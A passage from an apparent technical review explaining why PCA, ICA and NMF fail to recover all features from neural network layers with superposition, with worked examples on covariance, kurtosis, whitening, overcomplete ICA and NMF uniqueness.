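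Another way to avoid the limit is to use only part of the data. If all but a few features stay constant over some set of inputs, the constant ones shift x by a fixed amount, which subtracting the average removes. A linear map can then recover the features that vary, as long as their directions are linearly independent, which requires that there be at most d of them. In the three-direction example, the basis (w₁, w₂) recovers f₁ and f₂ perfectly on all inputs where feature 3 is off. NMF can work on a single image for the same reason.

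The condition concerns how many features vary anywhere in the set, which can be much larger than the number active on one input. If each token has ten active features and unrelated tokens share none, 52 tokens involve 520 features, more than a 512-dimensional layer can separate linearly. Nearby positions in one photograph share many features, so an image is a more favourable case than a random sample of text. Analysing many small sets separately could yield more than d directions in total, but the choice of which set's basis to apply to a new input would depend on that input, so the procedure as a whole would no longer be linear.

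Opposed features offer a simpler way to go beyond d. Suppose two features have non-negative values f₁ and f₂, point in opposite directions along the same axis, and are never active together. The score on this axis is f₁ − f₂, so a positive score can only come from feature 1 and a negative score only from feature 2. Splitting every score into its positive and negative parts can therefore turn d axes into as many as 2d one-sided detectors. This doesn't conflict with the rank argument, because splitting a score by its sign is nonlinear.

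If the two features are independent, they will sometimes be active together and cancel. For on-off features each active with probability p, Shi and colleagues calculate that the split scores have an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p). For features active on 1% of inputs, R² is 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the best linear reading.

Networks do learn opposed pairs, even though the Welch bound counts them as the worst possible arrangement because their overlap has size 1. When Elhage and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to store up to 400 features in 30 dimensions, it used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, because the features had formed opposed pairs. Prieto and colleagues saw the same with 12 correlated features in six to ten dimensions. Researchers who interpret PCA or ICA components should therefore look at both ends of each one. Even then, 512 axes could provide at most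 1,024 detectors, a quarter of the number needed for 4,096 features.

### Why more directions are not enough

A method that returns more than d directions could not separate more than d features by linear projection alone, because the rank of RW is at most d however many rows R has. This is why projecting onto the correct directions in the pentagon example still gave wrong values.

In the three-direction example, the three projections always add up to zero, so any two of them determine the third. When feature 1 alone is active with value 1, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5 instead of the correct 1, 0 and 0. R would give the right answer for each feature on its own only if RW were the identity, and no choice of R makes that true.

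In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, a classifier trained to the optimum represents the underlying variables of its data up to a linear transformation. The proof assumes as many dimensions as variables, in which case one more linear map would recover the variables. For layers with fewer dimensions than features, they turn to sparse coding, which searches for a small set of active features that accounts for each activation vector. This set differs from input to input, so a single matrix cannot recover the features.

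The network faces the same limit, since every neuron in the next layer also begins with a linear reading. But a neuron only has to respond to the few features that matter for its output. Its activation function can remove some of the interference from other features, and the neuron can still work with what remains. An interpretability method for listing every feature also needs a nonlinear step. In the three-direction example, replacing negative scores with zero is enough when only one feature is active.

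## What does PCA find when features are superposed?

PCA returns at most d components, so it must miss at least n − d of the feature directions, but it could still return the other d. Whether it returns any of them depends on the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, from which PCA computes its components. This matrix has a simple form when the features are independent.

### The covariance of the activations

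The covariance matrix C is a d × d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron's output, and the other entries measure how pairs of neurons vary together. PCA's components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C scales without turning. Each component's eigenvalue is the variance of its scores, and scores on different components are uncorrelated, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) note in *Principal component analysis*.

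If the features are independent and feature i has variance vᵢ, then

C = v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + v₂w₂w₂ᵀ + … + vₙwₙwₙᵀ

The variance of the activations along a unit vector u is therefore the sum of vᵢ(u·wᵢ)² over all features. PCA finds the u that maximises this sum, and the sum doesn't favour a u that matches a single feature. Ten features of variance 1 that each have a dot product of 0.4 with u contribute 1.6 in total, while one such feature pointing exactly along u contributes 1.

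In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, equal variances of 1 give C = 1.5I, where I is the identity matrix. The variance is then 1.5 in every direction, so PCA has no basis for choosing one over another. *Seven confluence principles*, a study of statistical methods in chemistry, notes that when eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the eigenvectors is equally good. Software would still return two perpendicular components, but their directions would depend on sampling noise.

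The same thing happens with the regular pentagon, and with any set of directions for which WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Ivanitskiy et al. and Shi et al. both discuss such sets, called tight frames. For unit vectors, tight frames are exactly the arrangements with the smallest possible total squared overlap. So a layer that minimizes this overlap for equally variable features also leaves PCA with no preferred direction.

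Unequal variances do give PCA a preference. If feature 1 has variance 4 and the other two have variance 1, the eigenvalues are 4.5 and 1.5, and the first component lies exactly along w₁. Its score is the plain projection calculated earlier,

f₁ − ½(f₂ + f₃)

so PCA has found the direction of feature 1 but not a clean reading of its value. The second component must be perpendicular to w₁. Its score is 0.87(f₂ − f₃), and its direction is 30 degrees away from the nearest feature axis. The two scores are uncorrelated, as PCA requires, but features 2 and 3 affect both of them.

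The first component matches w₁ only because the example is symmetric. With variances of 4, 2 and 1, it is about 10 degrees away from w₁, and neither component points along a feature direction.

### What PCA misses even without superposition

Different sets of features can have the same covariance. Three features of variance 1 at 120 degrees give C = 1.5I, as do two perpendicular features of variance 1.5 and five features of variance 0.6 arranged in a pentagon. PCA cannot distinguish these layers, although only the one with two features is free of superposition. The distributions of their activation vectors differ in properties such as sparsity, but the covariance does not depend on those properties.

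PCA can also fail when there are no more features than dimensions. If two features have equal variance and their directions are 60 degrees apart, PCA finds one component halfway between those directions and another perpendicular to the first. The scores on these components are proportional to f₁ + f₂ and f₂ − f₁. For d independent features in d dimensions, PCA recovers every direction only if the directions are perpendicular and the features contribute different amounts of variance.

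PCA ranks components by variance, which puts rare features at a further disadvantage. A feature that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a feature active on half of all inputs and about 0.001 for one active on a thousandth of them. The rare feature would need a value about 16 times as large to contribute as much variance, so it has little influence on the leading components. A later component can match its direction exactly only if that direction is perpendicular to all the earlier components.

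A feature may contribute little variance and still matter a great deal to the network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two independent properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network classified both perfectly on new data, and its last step was equally simple for each. But in the layer before that step, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. The first few principal components separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature and hardly at all by the hard one.

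This happens partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap, and making a feature more common in the data had an effect similar to making it easier. The earlier experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) included networks with one hard feature and one to four easy ones. Each added easy feature pushed the hard one into later components, and with four it was difficult to see without labels. A researcher who keeps only the leading components could discard a feature the network relies on, even in a layer that represents just five features.

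*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, also lists the ranking by variance and the perpendicular components as PCA's main weaknesses. It notes that PCA did worse than most other methods in recent tests on language models.

### A linear model and a ReLU model

PCA would be a better guide to a network's features if networks compressed information the way PCA does. Elhage and colleagues compared two small networks that differ only in their last step. Each takes a list f of 20 feature values, compresses it to five numbers, x = Wf, and tries to rebuild the list:

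linear model: f̂ = WᵀWf + b

ReLU model: f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Here b is a list of constants that the network learns along with W. Each feature was zero with a probability that the researchers varied between experiments, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss weighted each feature's squared error by its importance, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it.

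The linear model gave the five most important features a dimension each and did not store the other 15, however sparse the features were. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than five. The less important features began to share dimensions first, initially as opposed pairs, and the most important ones last. A larger version with 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

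We can see why sparsity makes no difference to the linear model by writing out its expected loss. If all features are independent and have variance v, and b takes its best value, feature i contributes

v × importance of i × [(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + sum over j ≠ i of (wᵢ·wⱼ)²]

The first term in the brackets is the loss from not storing the feature fully, and the second is the loss from interference. Sparsity affects only v, which multiplies the whole loss, so it cannot change which W is best. Elhage and colleagues conclude that a linear model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. When the features are equally important, sharing dimensions is no worse than dropping features. For three such features in a plane, dropping one gives the same total loss as spreading the error over all three.

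The ReLU breaks this tie when features are very sparse, because it removes negative interference on inputs with a single active feature. A slightly negative b also removes small positive interference. Storing an extra feature then adds little error unless two interfering features are active together.

*The Persian Rug* (2024), which analyses a related model, cites a proof that the best solutions of the linear version correspond directly to PCA. But this is PCA of the feature values f, and a researcher studying a trained network has only the activation vectors x. The experiment therefore shows when a network stores its features as PCA would, but not that PCA can later find them in the activations.

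Elhage and colleagues found features arranged in opposed pairs in 30 dimensions. Suppose 60 equally variable features form such pairs, with one pair along each of 30 perpendicular axes. Each axis then carries the same variance, so the covariance is again a multiple of the identity. PCA could return any 30 perpendicular directions, even though the features lie exactly along one such set.

### Features that occur together

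So far the features have been independent. If two features a and b have equal variance and tend to occur together, their sum varies more than their difference. The first principal component of the two values is (a + b)/√2 and the second is (a − b)/√2. A network that can store only one number per pair loses the least by storing the sum.

Elhage and colleagues tested a network with six features in two dimensions, arranged in three pairs. The two features of a pair were always active on the same inputs, but their values on those inputs were unrelated. We calculate that when features are rare, the sum of a pair has about seven times the variance of the difference. When each feature was active on up to about 5 per cent of inputs, the network kept all six separate, in a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, the network replaced one pair after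 another with its sum, and from about 50 per cent the solution looked like PCA.

Once a pair has collapsed, w_a and w_b are the same vector, so x depends only on a + b. No method can recover a and b separately from the activations, even with an overcomplete dictionary. Elhage and colleagues see PCA and superposition as complementary strategies, with PCA favoured when features are correlated and superposition when they are sparse.

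In the pairs experiment, every principal component carried significant variance, so leaving any out merged features. Prieto and colleagues argue that features need not merge when their correlations form a richer pattern. They trained linear and ReLU networks on 12 features whose correlations followed a circle, with each feature most correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network placed the features around a circle, as the linear network did, and each feature kept its own position.

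Prieto and colleagues found a similar circle when they trained a ReLU network on real text. The network's input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage, and the network had to compress this list to 1,000 numbers. They then applied PCA to the learned directions for the names of the 12 months. The first two components showed the months in a circle, with words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. PCA of the month words in the data also gave a circle.

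Neither of the two components represents a single month. The plane they span usefully shows how the months relate to one another, but PCA did not discover the month features, because Prieto and colleagues already knew which directions represented them.

Language models might show such patterns because their training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Storing 10,000 words separately and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that add up to about 10,000, while a PCA-like solution in 1,000 dimensions needs only 1,000. In the text experiment, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

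### The space the leading components span

PCA often estimates the space that several components span more reliably than the individual components. *SuperPCA* (2026) analyses Gaussian data in which a few strong signals account for most of the variation. In this setting, the space spanned by the leading components contains significant information about the signals even with far less data than is needed to estimate each component accurately. So if two components have almost the same variance, it is safer to interpret the plane they span than either one alone.

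Researchers also use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions before applying another method. In a layer with superposition, this can make the next step harder. If we keep 256 of 512 dimensions, the Welch bound for 4,096 directions rises from 0.041 to 0.061, so even the best possible arrangement has larger overlaps. Discarding components may do little harm if they contain almost no variance, but they may also contain most of the signal from rare features.

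PCA may work better on a well-chosen part of the data. Elhage and colleagues trained a larger network on two sets of features, where the features within each set tended to occur together. The network as a whole was in superposition, but the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. They suggest that if real networks do the same, researchers could legitimately apply PCA to inputs that involve only one set. PCA would then recover the space that the set spans, but it would find the individual directions only if the features differed in variance.

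### Rotating the components

Psychologists had a related problem with factor analysis of test results, because the best-fitting components were often hard to interpret. A common remedy is to rotate the axes within the space spanned by the leading k components. As *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* explains, this leaves the quality of the fit unchanged. The most popular version is varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958. It chooses the rotation that maximizes the variance of the squared scores, which favours axes with a few large scores and many near zero.

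In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue that data contain evidence about the right axes when the underlying factors are independent and non-Gaussian, because rotating such factors changes their joint distribution. Statisticians had long objected that the chosen axes can't mean anything if every rotation fits equally well, but Rohe and Zeng reply that this holds only for Gaussian factors. They prove that varimax finds the right axes, given enough data, if the factors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Sparse features easily meet this condition, since any factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time does.

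Varimax can therefore fix some of PCA's failures. For two sparse features 60 degrees apart, PCA gives scores proportional to their sum and difference. If we rescale both scores to equal variance and rotate them by 45 degrees, we recover f₁ and f₂, apart from a constant offset. Rohe and Zeng also applied varimax to the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of the principal components showed streaks of articles at an angle to the axes, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) tests whether the vectors of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space, have any preferred directions, and then applies varimax to them.

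However, the guarantee assumes that there are as many factors as components, and rotating k axes gives only k axes. In the plane with three feature directions, no two directions are perpendicular, so a pair of perpendicular axes can line up with at most one of the three. Whichever rotation varimax chooses, at least two of the three features will contribute to both scores.

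## What does ICA find when features are superposed?

Varimax can only line up perpendicular axes with the data. Independent component analysis (ICA) also ends with a rotation, but it first rescales the activation vectors so that feature directions can become perpendicular even if they weren't before. If a layer has d dimensions and no more than d features, this is enough to recover every sparse, independent feature. If it has more, the feature directions still affect the data in a way that ICA can detect and PCA cannot, but ICA returns at most d of them, most only approximately.

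### Centre, whiten, rotate

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain the method with two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices, which the ICA literature calls sources, without knowing how they were mixed. In a neural network layer, the features are the sources and the matrix W mixes them.

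The first step is to subtract the average activation vector. The second step, whitening, uses the eigenvectors and eigenvalues that PCA computes. If the columns of E are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and the diagonal matrix D holds the eigenvalues, the whitened vector is

z = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x

Its scores have variance 1 in every direction, so PCA could find nothing more in it.

Whitening also changes the feature directions. If each feature has variance 1, the covariance of z is W̃W̃ᵀ, where the columns of W̃ are the whitened feature directions. Whitening makes this covariance the identity matrix, so when W̃ is square, its columns are perpendicular unit vectors. In the earlier example of two equally variable features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, the variance is 1.5 along the line halfway between the directions and 0.5 perpendicular to it. Whitening shrinks the data along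 that line and stretches them perpendicular to it, which leaves the two directions 90 degrees apart.

After whitening, only a rotation remains to be found. Hyvärinen and Oja remark that whitening solves half of the problem, and for 512 features in 512 dimensions it reduces the number of unknowns from 262,144 to 130,816.

The third step is to choose the rotation whose scores are least Gaussian, since mixtures of features tend towards a Gaussian. Excess kurtosis is one measure of this. For a score y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and about 95 for a feature that equals 1 on one per cent of inputs and 0 otherwise.

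FastICA, the algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja describe, starts from a random unit vector u and repeats one update, rescaling u to length 1 each time:

new u = average of [z g(u·z)] − u × average of [g′(u·z)]

Here g is the derivative of the function that measures departure from a Gaussian. With g(y) = y³, the measure is kurtosis. If there are d features with equal kurtosis, each update cubes the overlaps between u and the whitened feature directions, apart from a common factor. Overlaps of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.92 and 0.39 after one update, and 1.00 and 0.08 after two, so u soon points along the feature it was closest to at the start.

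FastICA keeps its components perpendicular in the whitened space so that several searches don't end at the same feature. It can find the components one at a time, subtracting each new u's projections onto the earlier ones, or it can adjust them all together so that none takes precedence. This constraint introduces no error if the whitened feature directions are already perpendicular.

### When are the components the features?

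ICA's classical guarantee goes back to *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994). *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2004) states the core result that, under mild assumptions, a linear map from one vector with independent entries to another such vector can only reorder and rescale the entries. So if ICA finds d independent scores for a layer with d features, those scores are the features, up to order and scale.

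Eriksson and Koivunen (2004) extended Comon's conditions in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*. They showed that a linear map can separate the sources if and only if the sources' directions are linearly independent and at most one source is Gaussian. Unlike PCA, ICA needs neither perpendicular directions nor unequal variances. But more than d directions cannot be linearly independent, so the guarantee never applies to all the features of a layer with superposition.

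Comon's proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which still applies when the conditions of his guarantee fail. If two sums of the same independent variables are independent, any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. Sparse features are far from Gaussian, so two ICA scores that share even one feature are dependent, although whitening has made them uncorrelated. All d scores can be independent only if each feature contributes to exactly one of them, so that all the features lie along d lines.

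Opposed pairs satisfy this condition, so ICA can find the axes that PCA missed in the earlier example of 30 such pairs. This works because the score along each correct axis is the difference of two sparse features and is strongly non-Gaussian. Splitting the scores by sign then separates the two members of each pair, except when both are active.

In other superposed layers, no set of d scores is independent. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that when the ICA model doesn't hold, the algorithm still finds the directions in which the data look least Gaussian, which statisticians call projection pursuit. We can calculate whether those directions are related to features.

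### Why feature directions stand out

Suppose that the features are independent, with equal variance and the same excess kurtosis κ. Before we divide by the squared variance, kurtosis is the average of y⁴ minus three times the square of the average of y². Hyvärinen and Oja give two rules for this quantity: it adds up over independent terms, and multiplying a term by a number a multiplies it by a⁴. The excess kurtosis of the score along a unit vector u is therefore

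κ × [sum of (u·wᵢ)⁴] / [sum of (u·wᵢ)²]²

PCA uses only the squared overlaps, so ten features with an overlap of 0.4 could outweigh one feature pointing exactly along u, by 1.6 to 1. With fourth powers, the ten contribute only 0.26 in total, and the single feature still contributes 1.

The same effect appears on a larger scale with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, where feature directions are random and each feature is active on one per cent of inputs. Along a random direction u, the squares of the overlaps sum to 8 and the fourth powers of the overlaps sum to about 0.047, so the excess kurtosis is 95 × 0.047/64, or 0.07. Along a feature direction, that feature adds about 1 to both sums, so the excess kurtosis is 95 × 1.047/81, or about 1.2, which is 18 times as much. Whitening raises it to about 1.5 because it evens out the interference.

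We can repeat the calculation for other numbers of features in the same 512 dimensions.

| Features | Excess kurtosis along a feature | Excess kurtosis along a random direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10.7 | 0.28 | 39 |
| 4,096 | 1.2 | 0.07 | 18 |
| 16,384 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 6 |
| 65,536 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 2.3 |

Feature directions remain distinguishable from random ones far beyond 512 features, although the contrast fades as n approaches d². Real models seem to show a similar contrast. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) observed that the directions sparse autoencoders (networks that learn overcomplete dictionaries) find in language models are much less Gaussian than random directions.

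The calculation treats all features as equally common, which favours ICA. On its own, a rarer feature has a larger kurtosis. But in superposition, nearly all the variance along its direction comes from other features, and its contribution to the fourth moment shrinks in proportion to how often it is active. If one feature is active on 0.1 per cent of inputs and the others on one per cent, the kurtosis along its direction is about 0.22. If it is active on 0.01 per cent, the kurtosis is 0.085, hardly above the 0.07 of a random direction. So ICA, like PCA, tends to miss rare features.

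With a small sample, the search can also settle on a direction that isn't a feature. A typical whitened vector in 512 dimensions has length √512, or about 23. If u points straight at one vector in the sample, that vector's score is about 23, and the fourth power of the score is about 262,000. In a sample of 100,000 vectors, this one vector raises the excess kurtosis by about 2.6, more than a real feature does. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that kurtosis can depend on a few extreme observations and recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as log cosh y.

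### Three directions with the same kurtosis

Kurtosis does not always distinguish feature directions from other directions. For three equally variable features at 120 degrees in a plane, the squared overlaps with a unit vector u sum to 1.5 and the fourth powers sum to 1.125, whichever way u points. The excess kurtosis along u is therefore always κ/2. Whitening only rescales the plane, so kurtosis-based ICA can identify the feature directions no better than PCA can.

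Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, does reveal the features. It depends on the sum of the cubed overlaps, which is 0.75 cos 3θ when u makes an angle θ with w₁. This sum is largest in size when u points along one of the three feature directions or directly away from one. An ICA method based on skewness could therefore place its first component exactly along w₁. The second has to be perpendicular to the first, so the two scores are the same as those PCA gave when feature 1 had the largest variance. Features 2 and 3 still share the second component, whose score is 0.87(f₂ − f₃).

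When the features are rare, ICA with log cosh finds the same two components in the opposite order. The first is perpendicular to a feature, because that feature contributes nothing in this direction and the score is zero more often. The second then has to lie along the feature. A component can therefore be strongly non-Gaussian because it leaves a feature out rather than because it isolates one.

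### At most d components, all perpendicular

Four features in three dimensions show more clearly the problem with requiring perpendicular components. Suppose the feature directions point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found in their small trained networks. Kurtosis now identifies the features correctly, because it reaches its maximum of 0.58κ only along the four feature directions and their opposites. But ICA has only three components, which must be perpendicular, and any two feature directions overlap by −1/3, so at most one component can lie exactly along a feature direction.

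If FastICA finds its components one at a time, the first aligns exactly with one feature, and the other two must lie in the plane perpendicular to it. The remaining three features project onto this plane at 120 degrees to one another, which makes the kurtosis 0.5κ in every direction in the plane, so the directions of the last two components within it are random. ICA therefore recovers only one of the four feature directions.

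Adjusting all three components together gives a compromise. Each can lie within 16 degrees of a different feature direction, and their total kurtosis is higher than before. The first score is then

0.96f₁ − 0.19f₂ − 0.19f₃ − 0.58f₄

The other two scores have the same form, with features 1, 2 and 3 changing places. Feature 4 has no component of its own and contributes −0.58 times its value to each of the three scores.

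In 512 dimensions the compromise is mild at first. After FastICA has placed 50 components, a typical random feature direction still has a cosine of 0.95 with the space perpendicular to them. After 256 components the cosine is 0.71, and the last component has to take the only perpendicular direction left. If we instead take 512 random feature directions and make them perpendicular while moving them as little as possible, each ends up about 32 degrees from where it started. A favourable choice of 512 features would reduce these angles, but the other 3,584 features would still have no component.

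Even when a component lies exactly along a feature direction, its score includes interference from other features. With 4,096 evenly spread directions, the feature supplies one eighth of the score's variance and interference supplies the rest. A person who looked at the inputs with the highest scores might never notice the interference, because most of those inputs contain the feature. The score averages 1 when the feature is active, and the interference has a standard deviation of only 0.26. If the interference is roughly Gaussian, about 98 per cent of the inputs that score above 1 contain the feature.

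### Identifying directions without separating features

Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) noted that PCA and ICA do not model noise separately from the signal or allow more directions than the data have dimensions. The limit on directions comes from the standard ICA algorithm rather than the principle of independence, so overcomplete ICA can remove it and look for n > d directions in d dimensions.

Higher-order statistics contain much more information than the covariance, so the data may be able to determine many more directions than there are neurons. Specifying the directions of 4,096 features in 512 dimensions takes about 2.1 million numbers. The covariance matrix has only 131,328 distinct entries, but the table of fourth-order statistics, which records how every group of four neurons varies together, has about 2.9 billion.

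Eriksson and Koivunen distinguish identifiability from separability. A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines the mixing directions, up to order, sign and scale. It is separable if a linear map also recovers the sources. They prove that a model is identifiable, even with more sources than dimensions, if every source is non-Gaussian and no two mixing directions lie along the same line. So two neurons are enough, in principle, to identify the directions of any number of features. Separability still requires the directions to be linearly independent.

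In the colour example, skewness can identify the directions for red, green and blue in a plane if the three values vary independently. But dark red and salmon pink are still at the same point, so no linear map can tell them apart.

The identifiability theorem assumes that we know the distribution of the data exactly. Even then, a single Gaussian source can be enough to make the directions in an overcomplete model ambiguous. This is a concern for real layers, whose activations may include a remainder that sparse features do not explain.

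Under further conditions, Eriksson and Koivunen also show that the data determine the distribution of each source. We could then know how often a feature is active without knowing whether it is active on a given input. To estimate each feature's value on a given input, Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997), in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, assumed that the values follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The resulting estimates are sparse and depend nonlinearly on the data. In *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (2000), they described the approach as a generalization of ICA that can separate more sources than there are mixtures.

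### Finding more than d directions

*Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues, 2019) explains why standard ICA does not extend to the case with more sources than dimensions. We can still whiten the data, and W̃W̃ᵀ is still the identity. But W̃ has more columns than rows, so its columns cannot all be perpendicular, and the problem does not reduce to finding a rotation.

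They work with the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ instead of the vectors wᵢ. More than d vectors in d dimensions are always linearly dependent, but up to d(d + 1)/2 symmetric d × d matrices can be linearly independent. For example, in the plane, w₃ = −w₁ − w₂ depends on the other two vectors, but the matrices w₁w₁ᵀ, w₂w₂ᵀ and w₃w₃ᵀ are linearly independent.

The algorithm computes many covariance matrices from the same data, each time giving extra weight to the activation vectors that lie further along some vector t. This reweighting changes the variance of each feature but introduces no correlation between features, because they are independent. Every weighted covariance is therefore a sum of the same n matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ with different coefficients, and enough of them determine the space that these matrices span. The algorithm then searches that space for a matrix built from a single direction, using semidefinite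 programming, a form of optimization over matrices.

The method requires the n matrices to be linearly independent, which limits n to d(d + 1)/2, but independence is not sufficient. For example, three directions in a plane reach this limit, but their matrices span all symmetric 2 × 2 matrices, so we cannot tell from the span which three directions produced it. Podosinnikova and colleagues conjecture from experiments that the search succeeds for up to about d²/4 sources, which is 65,536 in 512 dimensions. They prove that, for random directions, it can recover a direction with high probability for n up to nearly 2d log d. This is about 6,400 in 512 dimensions, enough for the 4,096 features of our example if the asymptotic result already holds at that size.

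Each search yields only one direction. Podosinnikova and colleagues see no straightforward way to remove a found direction and search for the next, so they repeat the search from different settings and cluster the results. They estimate only the mixing directions and point to dictionary learning methods for estimating the source values.

### Fourth powers and overcomplete dictionaries

Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, connect this search directly to dictionary learning. Earlier theoretical work on dictionaries with exactly d directions looked for the projection with the sparsest scores, because those scores had to be the values of one feature. With more than d directions, no projection returns those values, so Qu and colleagues look for the dictionary's columns instead. They choose the unit vector u that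 maximizes the average fourth power of the score u·x.

If the feature directions form a tight frame, the variance of the score is the same for every u. Maximizing the score's average fourth power therefore also maximizes its kurtosis. This is FastICA's search for a single component, without the requirement that later components be perpendicular to earlier ones. For sparse random values, the average fourth power depends on u only through the sum of (u·wᵢ)⁴. This sum is large when one overlap u·wᵢ is much larger than the rest, which happens when u is close to a column of W.

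They prove that every local maximum lies close to a column of W, up to sign, if W is a tight frame with overlaps below 1/40 and fewer than three features per dimension. A search from a random starting point would then always arrive near a real feature direction. In the part of the space where one overlap already dominates, the theorem allows at least 64 features per dimension, and the maximum has a cosine similarity of at least about 0.99 with a column.

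These conditions exclude our example, since the Welch bound for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions is 0.041, which exceeds 1/40. With the constants in the proof, the global result is even more restrictive. For two features per dimension, the overlaps would have to be below about 0.000004, which the Welch bound allows only in at least about 30 billion dimensions. The number of samples in the global guarantee also grows with the sixth power of the dimension. The theorem helps explain why such searches can work, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work on a real layer.

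Without the requirement that components be perpendicular, there can be more than d directions, but repeated searches can then return the same feature. If all 4,096 maxima were equally easy to reach from a random start, finding them all would take about 36,000 searches on average. Rare features have lower maxima, so their directions would probably take longer to find.

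## What does NMF find when features are superposed?

ICA can find more than d directions only if it drops its standard algorithm's requirement that components be perpendicular. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) needs no such change, because its definition allows the number of components k to exceed d. It also requires the amount of each feature to be zero or positive, which suits many features. But NMF's components are fitted to reconstruct the data, and one component per neuron can already reconstruct non-negative data perfectly.

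### A cone around the data

NMF approximates each activation vector as a sum of components multiplied by scores, with no negative numbers in either. The usual algorithms search for the components and scores that give the smallest squared error over the whole sample.

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, describe the problem geometrically. The vectors built from the components with non-negative scores form a cone with its tip at zero. An exact factorization is a cone that contains every data point and stays inside the positive orthant, the region where no neuron's output is negative. With three neurons, a slice across the orthant is a triangle with one neuron at each corner. The data are a cloud of points in this triangle, and three components form a second triangle that must contain the cloud and stay inside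 the first.

The components tend to be parts because nothing can cancel. If a neuron is zero on some input, every component used to build that input must be zero on that neuron. Data with many zeros therefore favour components with many zeros. Lee and Seung made NMF popular in 1999 by applying it to photographs of faces. *Non-negative sparse coding* (Hoyer, 2002) recounts that their components resembled lips, noses and eyes, whereas PCA's covered the whole face. But the result depends on the data. *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) confirmed that NMF returns whole faces for another set of photographs. Earlier researchers had attributed this difference mainly to how well the faces were aligned.

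### When are the parts unique?

If every neuron is at least slightly active on every input, NMF's parts are not unique. The data then lie away from the boundary of the nonnegative orthant, so we can tilt all d neuron axes slightly towards the middle and still produce all the data from nonnegative combinations of them.

Donoho and Stodden proved that NMF has a unique solution for a family of images made of P parts, each of which can take A positions. Their theorem requires every combination of positions to occur in the data. It also requires each part in each position to have a pixel that no other part or position uses, a condition they call separability. They tested this on 256 images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF found all 16 limb positions. The torso, which appeared in every image, did not meet the theorem's conditions and left faint traces in several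 components. A feature that is always active in a neural network layer could contaminate the other components in the same way.

For a layer, this form of separability means that each feature has a neuron that responds only to that feature. The feature directions are then linearly independent, so there can be at most d of them, and the theorem never applies to a layer with superposition.

Later theorems replace separability with a weaker requirement, the sufficiently scattered condition. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) treats each input's scores as a point in a k-dimensional orthant. The points must spread widely enough for their cone to contain a round "ice-cream" cone that touches every wall of the orthant, but they don't have to reach the axes. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), an exact NMF is unique, up to order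 and scale, if both the scores and the components meet this condition. Sparse scores usually meet it, but components often don't. The theorem also assumes that k equals the rank of the data, which is at most d. As with ICA, the guarantee therefore doesn't cover superposition, where there are more than d features.

### The neurons as an exact solution

Any non-negative activation vector is the sum of the neuron axes, each multiplied by that neuron's output. With k = d, NMF can therefore return the neurons as components and the activations as scores with zero error, so no set of features can fit the activations better.

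Suppose a layer has three neurons and four features, with directions that we leave unscaled to keep the numbers simple:

a = (2, 1, 0), b = (1, 2, 0), c = (0, 1, 2), e = (1, 0, 2)

All three neurons are polysemantic. The first responds to a, b and e, the second to a, b and c, and the third to c and e.

In the slice across the orthant, the four features are the corners of a rectangle inside the triangle of neurons. They are the edges of the data cone, meaning that none of them is a non-negative combination of the other three. If we use a, b and c as components, NMF's best approximation of an input with only e active is 0.25a + 0.75c, which misses 30 per cent of the input's squared length. By symmetry, the error is the same whichever feature we leave out.

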